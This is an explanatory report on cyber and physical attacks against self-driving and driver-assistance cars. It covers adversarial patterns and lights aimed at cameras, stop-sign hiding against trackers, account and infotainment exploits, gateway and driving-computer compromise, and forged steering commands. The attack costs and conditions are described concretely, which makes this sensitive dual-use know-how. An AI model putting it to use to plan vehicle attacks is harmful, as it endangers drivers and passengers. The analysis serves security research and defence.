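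University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The software in the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving software framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack also worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

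The attacker needs to understand stereo matching, and presumably needs a reasonable estimate of the distance and the camera's geometry, but doesn't need a neural network's parameters or adversarial optimization. The pattern can be small. Ordinary objects such as fences can cause similar errors without an attacker.

But not every repeating pattern works. In a test in *DepthVanish*, just repeating a pattern within a patch had almost no effect, and the software measured the distance to an object 7 metres away as 7.1 metres. The spacing and arrangement of the stripes probably have to suit the camera and the matching method.

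Before these patterns, *DoubleStar* (2021) used two strong lights to confuse the matching. The software matched one light in the left image with the other light in the right image, and so detected a nearby obstacle that didn't exist.

The braking test covers only the error that makes a vehicle seem too close. Braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, but making a stopped vehicle seem 20 metres farther away could be worse. A car that also measures distance with radar or lidar may detect that the measurements disagree. Cars that estimate distance from a single camera don't match two images, so deceiving them would require a different attack.

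### Light and tape at the lens

An attacker can also interfere with how the camera forms its image. Many cameras merge several exposures of a scene, which works well if the scene doesn't change between them. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption with rapidly pulsing light. A pulse may brighten one exposure but not the next, so the camera merges inconsistent exposures.

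A strong commercial flashlight programmed to emit a sequence of pulses can make a camera's picture dark, overbright or distorted, according to *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight*, a summary by the security writer Denis Laskov (2026). The attacker doesn't have to touch the car, whereas the radio interference that researchers have tested on cameras works only within centimetres. The attacker also doesn't need the driving model's parameters, because the attack spoils the picture before the model receives it.

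This attack does not work on cameras that capture the full range of brightness in a single exposure. If the car is moving, the attacker would also have to keep the beam on a small lens. Spoiling the picture mainly denies the car the use of its camera, and a car that detects the problem could slow down or rely on other sensors.

An attacker can also use light to add or change objects in the camera's image. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) reports an attack that projected patterns into a camera from a distance, using the camera's automatic exposure and lens flare, the stray light that bright sources scatter inside a lens.

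Putting tape on the sensor itself is simpler but requires contact. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack at the VehicleSec conference. The attacker places a particular kind of tape over a camera or a lidar unit (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Both are accessible from outside, so the attacker doesn't need to open the car. Applying tape to a parked car should take far less time than tampering with a camera cable, and the tape stays in front of the sensor wherever the car goes. But anyone who cleans or inspects the sensor could find it.

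| Attack | Contact and distance | Equipment | What it depends on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tape on a sign | Contact with the sign only | Black tape | An older sign-reading camera | 35 mph read as 85 mph |
| Screen on a lead vehicle | No contact, about 12 m | Vehicle with screen, cameras and GPS | The model's parameters, or those of a related model | 34 of 39 simulated routes diverted |
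| Repeating pattern | No contact with the target car | Projector | A stereo camera | Errors of up to 20 m farther or 12 m closer |
| Pulsed light | No contact | Programmed flashlight | A camera that merges successive exposures | Dark, overbright or distorted images |
| Tape on a sensor | Contact with the sensor | A particular kind of tape | A few moments beside the car | Can target cameras and lidar |

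### When hiding a sign makes a car run it

A car can still register a stop sign that its detector misses in many frames, because driving software usually tracks objects over time. A typical tracker accepts an object after the detector finds it in several frames in a row, and drops it only after several misses in a row. Between detections, the tracker estimates the object's position.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested how much this protects a car. They used three published methods for hiding stop signs against four object detectors, in five combinations, with patterns designed for those detectors. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator, where a car running a complete system with tracking, planning and control approached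 a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks hid the sign about 45 percent of the time on average, and the best attack hid it 71 percent of the time. But in the main test, the car never ran the altered sign at any speed at which it reliably stopped for an unaltered one.

Most of the successes came too far from the sign to matter. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

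v² / 2a

At 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, this gives about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. The attack has to make the tracker lose the sign, or never accept it, before the car gets that close. With one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If the tracker drops an object after six successive misses, and the misses are independent, the chance that any particular six frames will all be misses is

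(1 − 0.904)⁶ ≈ 0.0000008

or less than one in a million.

Gentler braking weakens this protection because the car has to react earlier. With a braking rate of 3.4 metres per second squared and a speed of 35 mph, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20 percent of tests with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then improved the attacks by concentrating on the distances that matter and by sampling sign sizes more realistically. Earlier methods gave every size equal weight. For a car approaching at constant speed, the number of frames *F* in which the sign has roughly size *s* follows

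dF/ds = η · W · f / (v · s²)

where η is the frame rate, *W* the sign's real width, *f* the focal length and *v* the car's speed. At 25 mph and 20 frames a second, the sign doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres, which takes about 36 frames. It doubles again between 20 and 10 metres in only 18. Small signs therefore deserve much more weight.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of runs on average. Against YOLO v5, one of the detectors, the rate was 100 percent at 35 mph, 80 percent at 30 and 10 percent at 25, even after an extra adjustment. Slower cars can brake later, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where printed patterns were weakest.

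Tracking therefore makes attacks harder, but an attacker who plans for it can often overcome it, at least in simulation and when the attacker knows the detector's parameters. Tracking also protects less against brief false obstacles. At 20 frames a second, the half-second stereo attack would last 10 frames, more than the three or four after which the trackers in this study accepted an object.

### Tests on commercial cars

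A manufacturer's sign recognition is a harder target, because the attacker has to compute the pattern on a substitute model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They chose the cars from five popular models made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but didn't reveal which four.

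They used the same three methods of hiding signs and computed each pattern on two substitute detectors. Two of the cars could read stop signs, three could read speed-limit signs, and one of these could read both. That made 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons.

The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, which could still read the attacked speed-limit signs. One of the two patterns came from a method whose original paper had reported less than 20 percent success on other models, so results on academic detectors could either overstate or understate how well an attack worked on a real car.

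The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original papers generally measured success frame by frame, while Wang, Xie and colleagues judged each complete approach to a sign. Judging the complete approach is a better measure of whether an attack would matter.

The researchers suggest that part of the gap arises because the cars store signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds, but these cars kept a sign until they had passed it.

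With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed every time the car could read it. An attacker who wants to add a false sign has to succeed only once. If the car has *m* separate chances to read a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance *i* with probability *qᵢ*, then

chance of hiding a real sign = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₘ

chance of adding a false sign = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₘ)

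An attacker with five chances and a 50 percent success rate at each will hide a real sign only 3 percent of the time, since every attempt must succeed, but will add a false one 97 percent of the time, since one success is enough. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to one of the attacks, its success rate at hiding signs fell from 57 to 7 percent, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

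The formulas treat each chance to detect the sign as independent, but the same sunlight and pattern affect all of them, so an attack that works once is more likely to keep working. The formulas probably make hiding a sign seem somewhat harder than it is.

Memory also doesn't fully explain the results on the cars. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reading, while the two successful attacks hid the stop sign from a car that had memory. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors and the substitute models must matter too, perhaps more.

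The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker, because it gave the cars in the test more time to read the sign correctly. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph.

Peri and Wool's defence for Ethernet cameras is strongest if a forged stop sign has to stay visible until the car stops. But three of the four cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested retained a sign that was visible for only one second, so a brief forgery may be enough. The study measured only what the cars displayed to the driver, not whether they braked.

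They didn't test attacks that change one sign into another, as McAfee's tape did. The outcome of such an attack would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. None of these studies tested a driverless car in commercial service either, so the low success rate applies only to attacks that hide signs from the sign displays in ordinary cars.

### Checking the camera against other sources

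A car can also compare the camera's image with other information, a technique engineers call sensor fusion. Lidar and radar can help it check whether a solid object is there. If a pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera, lidar should still detect something in the road. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the asphalt, lidar should find nothing standing there.

Whether this protects the car depends on how the software resolves the conflict. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, a false pedestrian can still stop the car. If it brakes only when both do, hiding a real pedestrian from the camera alone may be enough to cause a collision.

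Signs are harder to check, because radar can't read them. A map can record where stop signs and speed limits are, but it may be out of date, and the car has to obey real temporary signs that the map doesn't show. Wang, Xie and colleagues confirmed that 13 car brands use cameras to recognize signs, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the cars combined the camera with any other source. They placed their test signs on a roof, where no map would list them, so the cars that resisted the attacks did so without help from a map.

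Extra sensors also don't help if the attacker can deceive them together. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which coordinated physical attacks caused matching errors in camera and lidar data. Such an attack takes more equipment and more careful timing than putting up a sticker. A robotaxi that drives on cameras alone has no lidar or radar data to check a camera image against, so it has to use its other cameras, its map and earlier frames.

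## How far a remote break-in reaches

Someone who attacks a car over the internet can be far away, but starts outside all of its computers and has to work inwards. "Hacking a car" can mean anything from unlocking its doors with a stolen app account to running programs on its driving computer. An intruder who can start the engine remotely may still be unable to change any of the camera images.

If the cameras use serializer links, the intruder has to reach the driving computer to alter their frames. The frames are ordinary data in that computer's memory, so any program with enough permissions can read or overwrite them.

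| Stage | What it normally does | What an intruder there can typically do | Can the intruder alter the driving model's frames? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmaker's cloud accounts | Forward commands from the owner's app | Find, unlock and start the car, or lock the owner out | No |
| Infotainment or telematics unit | Runs the screen and phone connection, or links the car to the mobile network | Track the car, listen to the cabin, change what the screen shows | No |
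| Gateway | Filters traffic between the car's networks | Let through messages that it should block | No |
| Control networks | Carry short messages between ECUs | Forge commands or silence an ECU | No |
| Driving computer | Receives the camera images and runs the driving model | Read and alter frames, send driving commands | Yes |

A single flaw can let an intruder skip one of these stages. The last column assumes that the cameras use serializer links. If a camera uses Ethernet instead, an intruder may be able to forge its video from another compromised ECU on the same network.

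### The carmaker's cloud

A connected car keeps a mobile link to its maker's servers. When the owner taps "unlock" in the app, a server checks the account and forwards the command to the car. Someone who takes over the account can send the same command from anywhere.

The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) describes how the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry did this at two car brands. The brands' login servers had an administrator console that still used its default password. From there, the researchers could run their own code on the server that held the customer records, change a customer's email address and password, and sign in through the normal app. With the owner standing beside a test car, they unlocked it, started and stopped the engine, and locked the doors.

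The researchers tested the full attack in February 2026, only in the United States and only on cars they owned or had permission to use. The brands fixed the American systems about two hours after the researchers reported the problem. Shah also found a separate way into the brands' Australian systems. Together, the two attacks would have let the researchers send unlock and engine-start commands to the brands' cars in the United States, Canada and Australia.

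The researchers couldn't steer, brake or alter a camera image, because a car accepts only a fixed list of commands from an owner's account. To do more, an intruder would also need a flaw in the car software that receives those commands.

Those commands can still help with a camera attack. *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw that Curry and Shah found in Subaru's connected-car service in November 2024. An attacker who knew a customer's surname and postcode, or just the licence plate, could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate the car, and download a year of its location history, accurate to within 5 metres. Someone planning to alter a road sign has to know where the target will drive, and a year of past journeys would probably show that for most commuters.

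### The infotainment and telematics units

The telematics unit contains the car's mobile connection and transmits data about how the car is running. The infotainment unit runs the screen, navigation and phone pairing. Both have to accept data from outside the car, so they give intruders more opportunities than an ECU that only communicates with other ECUs.

The Hungarian consultancy PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in BlueSDK, a software package that several carmakers use for Bluetooth, and named them PerfektBlue. CyberScoop reports that the flaws could let an attacker run code on millions of vehicles. The affected makers included Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Skoda and a fourth that the researchers didn't name.

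An attacker has to be within Bluetooth range and pair a phone with the car. In the BBC article *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* (McManus, 2026), PCA's Gianfranco Vinucci calls this a one-click attack because the victim has to do something for it to work, and adds that there are several ways to trick people into it. heise online's *PerfektBlue* judged the danger to be generally much lower than the discoverers suggested. That seems fair for driving, because the flaws gave access to the infotainment unit and not to the computers that drive the car.

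An intruder in the infotainment unit can still do harm. Tamás Pentz, PCA's head of intelligence, told McManus that spying worried him most, since the unit can pick up the occupants' voices and has their routes. He added that an intruder could recalculate the route. In a car that drives itself to a destination, a changed route might send the passengers somewhere else without altering any camera image, although they could notice and the car would still avoid obstacles.

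In a separate study, PCA showed that an intruder can sometimes get from the infotainment system to critical functions such as steering. Pentz said this depends on how well the car separates the two, but that they can't be separated completely because functions like parking assistance need both the screen and control of the car. The security journalist Kovacs also mentions flaws PCA found in the electric Nissan Leaf that allowed remote spying and the physical takeover of several functions.

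Infotainment systems seem to contain many undiscovered flaws. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws at a three-day hacking competition in Japan in January 2026. But many of these flaws have little to do with driving. For the first day, Childs lists only one target that a carmaker had built into its cars, Tesla's infotainment system. The others were electric-car chargers and entertainment units that owners buy separately.

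The French security company Synacktiv won $35,000 for breaking into the Tesla system by combining two flaws. SecurityWeek's *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) reports that the researchers plugged in a USB stick, so the attack wasn't remote. McManus describes a similar flaw in the Honda Civic. Eric McDonald, who found it, named it "EvilValet" because anyone who drives the car, such as a parking attendant, could install their own software through the USB port.

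An attack like this takes much less time and skill at the car than splicing a camera cable. But it gives the attacker only the infotainment unit, and they would still have to find a way from there to the driving computer.

### The gateway

An intruder who can replace the gateway's software no longer has to get past its filter.

Researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, did this to Teslas twice. *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017) describes the first attack, from September 2016. The researchers entered a Model S over a wireless connection, took over the infotainment computer and the gateway, and reached the CAN bus. The attack worked whether the car was parked or being driven.

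Tesla responded by adding a signature check to the gateway. Tesla signs each piece of software with a secret key, and the car installs it only if the signature matches. The cryptography was sound, and Keen Lab didn't try to break it. *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team found a mistake in the software around the check and used it to install unsigned code. This second attack was in 2017, so the new protection lasted about a year at most.

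The second attack was much harder in other ways. Tesla had fixed almost all the publicly known flaws in the kernel, the core of the infotainment computer's operating system, so the team had to find a new one, which Nie and colleagues say took a lot of work. They needed one flaw to get into the car's web browser, another to take full control of the infotainment computer and a third to get past the gateway's check. If Tesla had fixed any one of the three, the attack would have failed until the team found a replacement.

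### The control networks

The best-known remote attack on a car's driving functions dates from 2015. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes how researchers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system and interfered with how it drove. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install a software fix.

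The Jeep attack shows that an intruder can reach a car's driving functions from the internet. But the researchers didn't alter camera images, and control of a CAN bus wouldn't let an intruder do so.

Newer versions of CAN won't necessarily be safer. Researchers from Georgia Tech and two other institutions analysed CAN XL, the latest version, which the industry expects to become the main network for driver-assistance systems. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws. The researchers also found that CAN XL's basic rules for sending messages and handling errors retain every known weakness of the older versions.

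Researchers confirmed flaws in the CAN XL standard on commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network that imitated a vehicle's. An attacker could intercept and replace messages, disconnect an ECU, or send different information to different ECUs. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. Because the flaws are in the standard, every device that follows it has them.

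An intruder must already control an ECU on the network to carry out any of these attacks. CAN XL doesn't give intruders a new way into the car, and few production cars use it yet. The researchers proposed changes to the standard that would prevent several of the attacks, and one manufacturer has already released a fix for its device.

An intruder on a control network might still affect how the car interprets its camera images. In the Teslas that Keen Lab studied, radar measurements reached the driving computer over CAN buses, some of which were private. An intruder who could forge those measurements could make the radar data match a false camera image or contradict a true one. A private bus makes this harder because the intruder would need to control a device on that bus.

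### The driving computer

Keen Lab's second attack chain also reached the computer that ran Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Nie and colleagues write that this computer had few connections to the outside world, which made it hard to find a way in. They eventually exploited a flaw in its updater, a program that installed new software and accepted instructions from the infotainment computer. The updater had full control of the Autopilot computer, so tricking it gave the team full control too. They attacked it from the infotainment computer, so they apparently didn't need to take over the gateway first.

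Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes what the team did with that access on a Model S running software from early 2018. The earlier chain of exploits had shown that an intruder could reach the driving computer over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. For the new experiments, the researchers studied the computer's software in detail and changed how it ran.

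The main Autopilot cameras connected through CSI interfaces to one of the computer's two main processors. The other processor and the infotainment computer had no direct connection to them. This wiring kept the images away from the rest of the car, which makes a remote attack on the camera feed seem impossible, but Keen Lab got around it by taking over the computer that received the images.

There, the team met most of the requirements for altering a camera feed:

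- The frames were in memory that several programs shared, and the software saved an extra copy for diagnosis, so an intruder could read them.
- The team replaced the camera's image with its own just before the neural network processed it, so an intruder could write frames too.
- The software files weren't encrypted, but parts of the neural network were in a form the team couldn't easily read. They treated it as a black box and found perturbations by trying many images.

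Time was the main obstacle. Each trial took at least a second because the team had to upload an image to the car and wait for the result. Their search method tested 50 candidate perturbations per round, so each round would take at least 50 seconds, long enough for a car at 108 km/h to travel 1.5 kilometres. An attacker would therefore have to search for a universal perturbation in advance, using another car with the same software.

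The clearest result involved the windscreen wipers, which this Tesla controlled with a camera and a separate neural network instead of a rain sensor. The network scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. A barely visible perturbation raised the score of one dry image from 0.01 to 0.82. When the team put the altered image into the driving computer, the wipers started and ran very fast.

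Wipers are a minor target, but the experiment covered every step from altering a camera frame in memory to moving a part of a production car.

The team also altered images given to the network that detected lanes. Strong noise along a lane line made the line disappear from the output, but weaker noise had almost no effect. Three tiny squares drawn on the image of the road made the network detect a lane that wasn't there. Keen Lab doesn't report driving the car with altered images.

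On the road, the team placed small stickers at an intersection instead of altering frames. The stickers led the car into the oncoming lane while it was steering itself, and using them required no break-in. The team also took over the steering with a wireless gamepad, by sending false steering commands from the driving computer. They could steer without restriction when the car was parked or using cruise control at high speed, but only at around 8 km/h just after the driver had shifted from reverse to drive.

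A summary by Tencent Keen Security Lab includes Tesla's replies. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported this research, and had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. About the stickers, Tesla said a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be prepared to do so. That reply is less reassuring for a car without a supervising driver.

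The software in these experiments is more than eight years old, and Tesla has since replaced the hardware and most of the driving software, so Keen Lab's exact attack no longer works. But the layout it exploited is still common, because a driving computer needs a connection to the rest of the car to receive updates and send commands. A flaw in the software at the end of that connection can give an intruder access to the camera frames.

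### Where the known flaws are

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive software flaws reported between January 2022 and September 2024. According to Öz, 36.2 percent were in external applications, such as phone apps and online services, 23.5 percent were in chips and embedded software, and 14.8 percent were in telematics.

A larger share of the flaws now involved external software than in research on the years 2010 to 2019. Nearly two thirds were still outside the external applications, so Göteborgs universitet's own summary, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, overstates the result when it warns that the security gaps have moved from the car's computer systems to apps and cloud services. The figures also partly reflect where people have been looking, since anyone can download and examine an app, while a driving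 computer is expensive and hard to get into.

The shift is mildly reassuring about camera attacks, because flaws in apps and cloud services are the furthest from the driving computer. The cases at the two car brands and Subaru show that an intruder's control at that stage can be limited. But such a flaw can be a first step if the car doesn't separate its systems properly, as Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, told Öz.

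Basu also stressed that not every reported flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the study can't show what share of cars could be hacked. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Shared code is another concern because a single flaw in it can put the products of several carmakers at risk, as PerfektBlue did. The researchers scanned 20 open-source projects that developers use in automotive software or to build it, and found 827 vulnerable libraries, which are ready-made components that projects often share. The 20 projects may not represent the whole industry.

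### Criminal attacks and AI

Pentz told McManus that most vulnerabilities currently appear only in research. He said no attacks of this kind were on record, either because criminals lack the technical means or because the return is too low.

That is no longer true of cloud accounts. *Hackers lock out and extort Li Auto smart car owners in Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported in November 2026 that criminals were taking over the master accounts of cars made by the Chinese company Li Auto, locking the owners out and demanding money to return control. A co-founder of an owners' club said that at least 20 owners had confirmed such attacks. *Популярные в России автомобили Li Auto взломаны хакерами и превращены в «кирпичи»* (CNews, 2026) reported that some of the cars no longer started and others lost many of their functions.

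*Li Auto owners in Russia lose cars to account hijacks* (2026) puts the ransom demands at up to 45,000 roubles. The criminals didn't need access to the gateway, the driving computer or a camera to make money. Someone who wants a ransom has little reason to spend months trying to reach the driving computer if a stolen account can stop the car from starting. Pentz's point about low returns probably still applies to camera attacks, but low returns wouldn't deter a government or anyone else whose aim is to cause crashes.

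His other explanation, a lack of technical means, may not hold much longer. McManus reports that AI in particular is making cars more vulnerable to hackers. In a 2026 survey of automotive software developers, 83 percent thought it likely that vehicles would be significant targets within three years, though the survey did not count actual attacks. AI also seems to be finding flaws in software that many products share. SecurityWeek reports that the latest releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fix 18 flaws, many of them potentially discovered by AI.

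Cheaper flaw-finding matters most for attacks that need several flaws in a row. If an intruder has to get through four stages, and *pᵢ* is the chance of finding a usable flaw at stage *i* within a given time, then

chance of completing the chain = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

Suppose an attack has four stages, each with a 30 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all four is then 0.8 percent. If AI tools double the chance at each stage to 60 percent, the overall chance rises 16-fold, to 13 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the stages aren't independent, since a team that can break into one computer is more likely to be able to break into the next. But the attacks that need the most stages, including those on the camera feed, would still gain the most from better tools.

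Carmakers can use the same tools. Mike Hawes, who heads the British motor industry's trade association, told McManus that manufacturers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and respond to risks faster. They have the advantage of seeing their own source code, but they often depend on suppliers for much of the rest of the code. Vinucci said that checking every line of every supplier's code was practically impossible. Carmakers also have to protect old cars whose hardware may not be able to run new defenses.

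### From one car to a fleet

An attacker who wants to install a device on a camera cable has to repeat the work for every car. A remote attack takes far more work to develop, but that work can then be reused on other cars with the same software. If installing the device takes *t* hours per car, developing the remote attack takes *C* hours, and using it takes almost no time per car, the total work for *N* cars is

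physical attack: N · t hours

remote attack: about C hours

The remote attack takes less work once *N* is greater than *C/t*. If developing it took 5,000 hours and installing each device took two, the two methods would break even at 2,500 cars. Someone who wants to harm one particular person would probably choose a simpler method, such as an altered sign. Remote access mainly appeals to someone who wants to affect many cars or can't get near the target.

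A universal perturbation can also be reused across cars, since cars with the same software version usually run the same driving model. The malicious software that adds it to the frames could activate only on a particular date or in a particular place. If that software were in the driving computers of a fleet, it could affect thousands of cars at once, whereas a sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it.

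The Jeep recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles because they shared one flaw. The Subaru flaw exposed every connected Subaru in three countries, but only to the commands available in the cloud. To alter camera images across a fleet, an intruder would need either a complete chain of exploits that reached the driving computer and worked on many cars, or control of a system that already reaches all of them.

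Software updates reach all of the car's computers. Pal (2026), in *Your next car's software update could become its biggest security risk*, reports experts' warnings that over-the-air updates create cybersecurity and national security risks that governments can no longer ignore. The car installs an update with full permissions, so the update can change any program on the driving computer, including the one that passes camera frames to the driving model. An intruder who could send a corrupted update wouldn't have to break through the infotainment unit or the gateway.

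Sending a corrupted update is difficult, however. In the system that Nie and colleagues describe, Tesla's server sent each car the download address for its update, and the car verified and decrypted the file before distributing its contents to the ECUs. Taking over the download server wouldn't have been enough, because the car should reject an altered file. An intruder would have to steal the carmaker's signing key, insert malicious code before the carmaker signs the update, or find a mistake in how the car checks it. Keen Lab found such a mistake in the gateway but used it only on its own test cars. Nobody in the cases above sent a corrupted update to customers.

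Differences between cars also limit how far one attack can spread. A flaw may exist in only some software versions, and cars with different cameras or processors may need different malicious code. Carmakers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small group of cars first and watching for problems, though this helps less against code that does nothing until a chosen date.

Remote updates also let a carmaker repair a fleet without recalling it to workshops, though the repair can still take months. The Bluetooth supplier began distributing its fix for PerfektBlue in September 2024, four months after PCA reported the flaws. PCA waited until July 2025 to publish the flaws so that carmakers had time to install the fix.

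## Why an intruder might alter images instead of sending commands

An intruder who controls a car's driving computer can alter its camera frames, but can usually also tell the car to turn or brake. This suggests an objection to adversarial attacks inside a hacked car:

1. Anyone who can rewrite frames inside a car can usually also command its steering or brakes.
2. False commands are simpler and more reliable than altered images.
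3. Altering images therefore adds little to a successful break-in.

The argument also assumes that the intruder cares only about how the car moves, but an intruder who wants a crash to look like an accident also cares what the car's records will show.

### From the images to the controls

Tencent Keen Security Lab's work on a Tesla is the best test of whether an attacker who can alter camera frames can also steer the car, because the team did both from the same driving computer. The lab reports that even with full control of that computer, the team couldn't steer just by sending false messages, because real ones carried a timestamp and a counter, and a second bus provided redundancy. The team instead changed the program that normally wrote the steering messages, so false steering angles went out with valid counters. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards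 oncoming traffic* reports that a Tesla spokesperson later told Forbes the company had fixed the steering flaw.

These obstacles didn't stop the team because they controlled the computer that normally sends the car's steering commands. Like that computer, most driving computers both receive images and send commands. If the cameras use dedicated cables (serializer links), a remote intruder can alter frames only on the driving computer. This strengthens the case that altering images is redundant, because an intruder who controls that computer can usually send commands directly.

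Some cars combine the two jobs in an even smaller unit. In Toyotas, the forward camera unit sends the lane-keeping system's steering messages, according to optskug's *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*, a record kept by openpilot users. An intruder who took over that unit could presumably alter both the images and the steering.

An intruder on an Ethernet network that carries camera video may be able to forge the video but have no way to send messages to the brakes.

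### How reliable false commands are

An intruder who sends false commands doesn't need a perturbation or any knowledge of the driving model's parameters. On the small robot that Nguyen and colleagues tested, overwriting the model's output changed the steering more than any attack on its input. But a false command still has to come at the right moment to cause a crash.

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested this on openpilot in the CARLA simulator. Their attack software read the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the car ahead. It waited for a dangerous moment, then changed the accelerator, brake or steering commands while staying within openpilot's safety limits.

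The attack created a hazard in 83.4 percent of 1,440 runs and an accident in 44.5 percent. Hazards included following too closely, leaving the lane and stopping for no reason. When the researchers chose the start and duration at random, the rates fell to 39.8 and 22.9 percent, even though the random attacks used stronger commands.

The results depended on the command and the road. Steering right caused an accident in all 240 runs, while steering left caused only one accident in 240 runs. This was largely because the car started near the right guardrail on a road that curved left. Braking alone caused no accidents. The hazards from steering right came after 1.4 seconds on average, too soon for the simulated driver, who needed 2.5 seconds to react. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking, encryption and intrusion detection, any of which could lower these rates in a real car.

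An intruder also needs to know how the car encodes its commands. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Kicking CAN Down the Road* that most manufacturers keep these formats secret, but that anyone can download decoded formats for many models. If the car accepts the commands, sending them seems simpler than altering images for an intruder who just wants a crash.

### Commands that the car can check

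Car makers can make false commands much harder to send by authenticating them. A common method is Secure Onboard Communication, or SecOC, a standard from AUTOSAR, a partnership that develops common software standards for cars. It adds a message authentication code computed from the secret key *k*, the message *m*, its identifier *ID* and a counter *c* that increases with each message:

tag = first *t* bits of MAC(k, ID, m, c)

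The sender transmits the tag and usually the last few bits of the counter with the message, and the receiver works out the full counter to check the tag. Replaying an old command fails because the counter has since increased. SecOC doesn't encrypt anything, so the intruder can still read the messages.

CAN messages are so short that they need short tags. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) includes a profile for CAN with a 28-bit tag and 4 bits of the counter, which together take up 4 bytes, half the data in a classic CAN message. Another profile uses a 24-bit tag. An intruder guessing at random needs an average of 2ᵗ attempts to guess a t-bit tag correctly. At 100 messages a second, that takes about two days for a 24-bit tag and a month for a 28-bit one. An intruder may be able to send messages faster, but each correct guess gets only one message accepted,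 and steering a car takes many messages.

SecOC doesn't help if the intruder controls a computer that is supposed to send the commands. In the design that *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) analyses, each car has its own keys, which never leave a protected part of the gateway's chip. This stops malicious software from copying the keys, but with enough permissions it could probably still use the chip to authenticate a false command.

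Sharing one key among many ECUs creates another weakness, because every unit that can check a tag can also produce one. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of a hacked multimedia system that impersonates the wheels and misleads the anti-lock brakes. Digital signatures avoid this because the receiver can check a signature but can't create one. However, AUTOSAR notes that the sender can't shorten a signature the way it can shorten a tag.

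Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) says the car was one of the first with SecOC. It describes how two researchers obtained the keys from the car's power-steering unit. SecOC is now common in newer Toyotas, including the Prius from 2023 and the Camry from 2025. optskug also lists protected control networks on Fords, starting with the 2023 Super Duty, and on newer GM vehicles.

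Many other cars still accept commands from added equipment. Comma's *Supported Cars* page lists 332 models that work with its driver-assistance device. The device replaces the car's own steering messages, so those cars evidently don't authenticate steering messages strictly enough to block the device.

A gateway can also block false commands, but only if they have to pass through it. Peri and Wool consider gateways the most common protection for CAN, and describe the Ethernet network in their scenario as less protected.

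### Letting the car stop itself

In Peri and Wool's study of forged stop signs, the intruder wants to steal the car or rob its cargo, so the car has to stop without crashing. Peri and Wool argue that doing this by direct command is complicated, because the intruder would have to coordinate the brakes, gears and engine while responding to traffic. An intruder who inserts a false stop sign or red light into the video can leave all of this to the car's own software.

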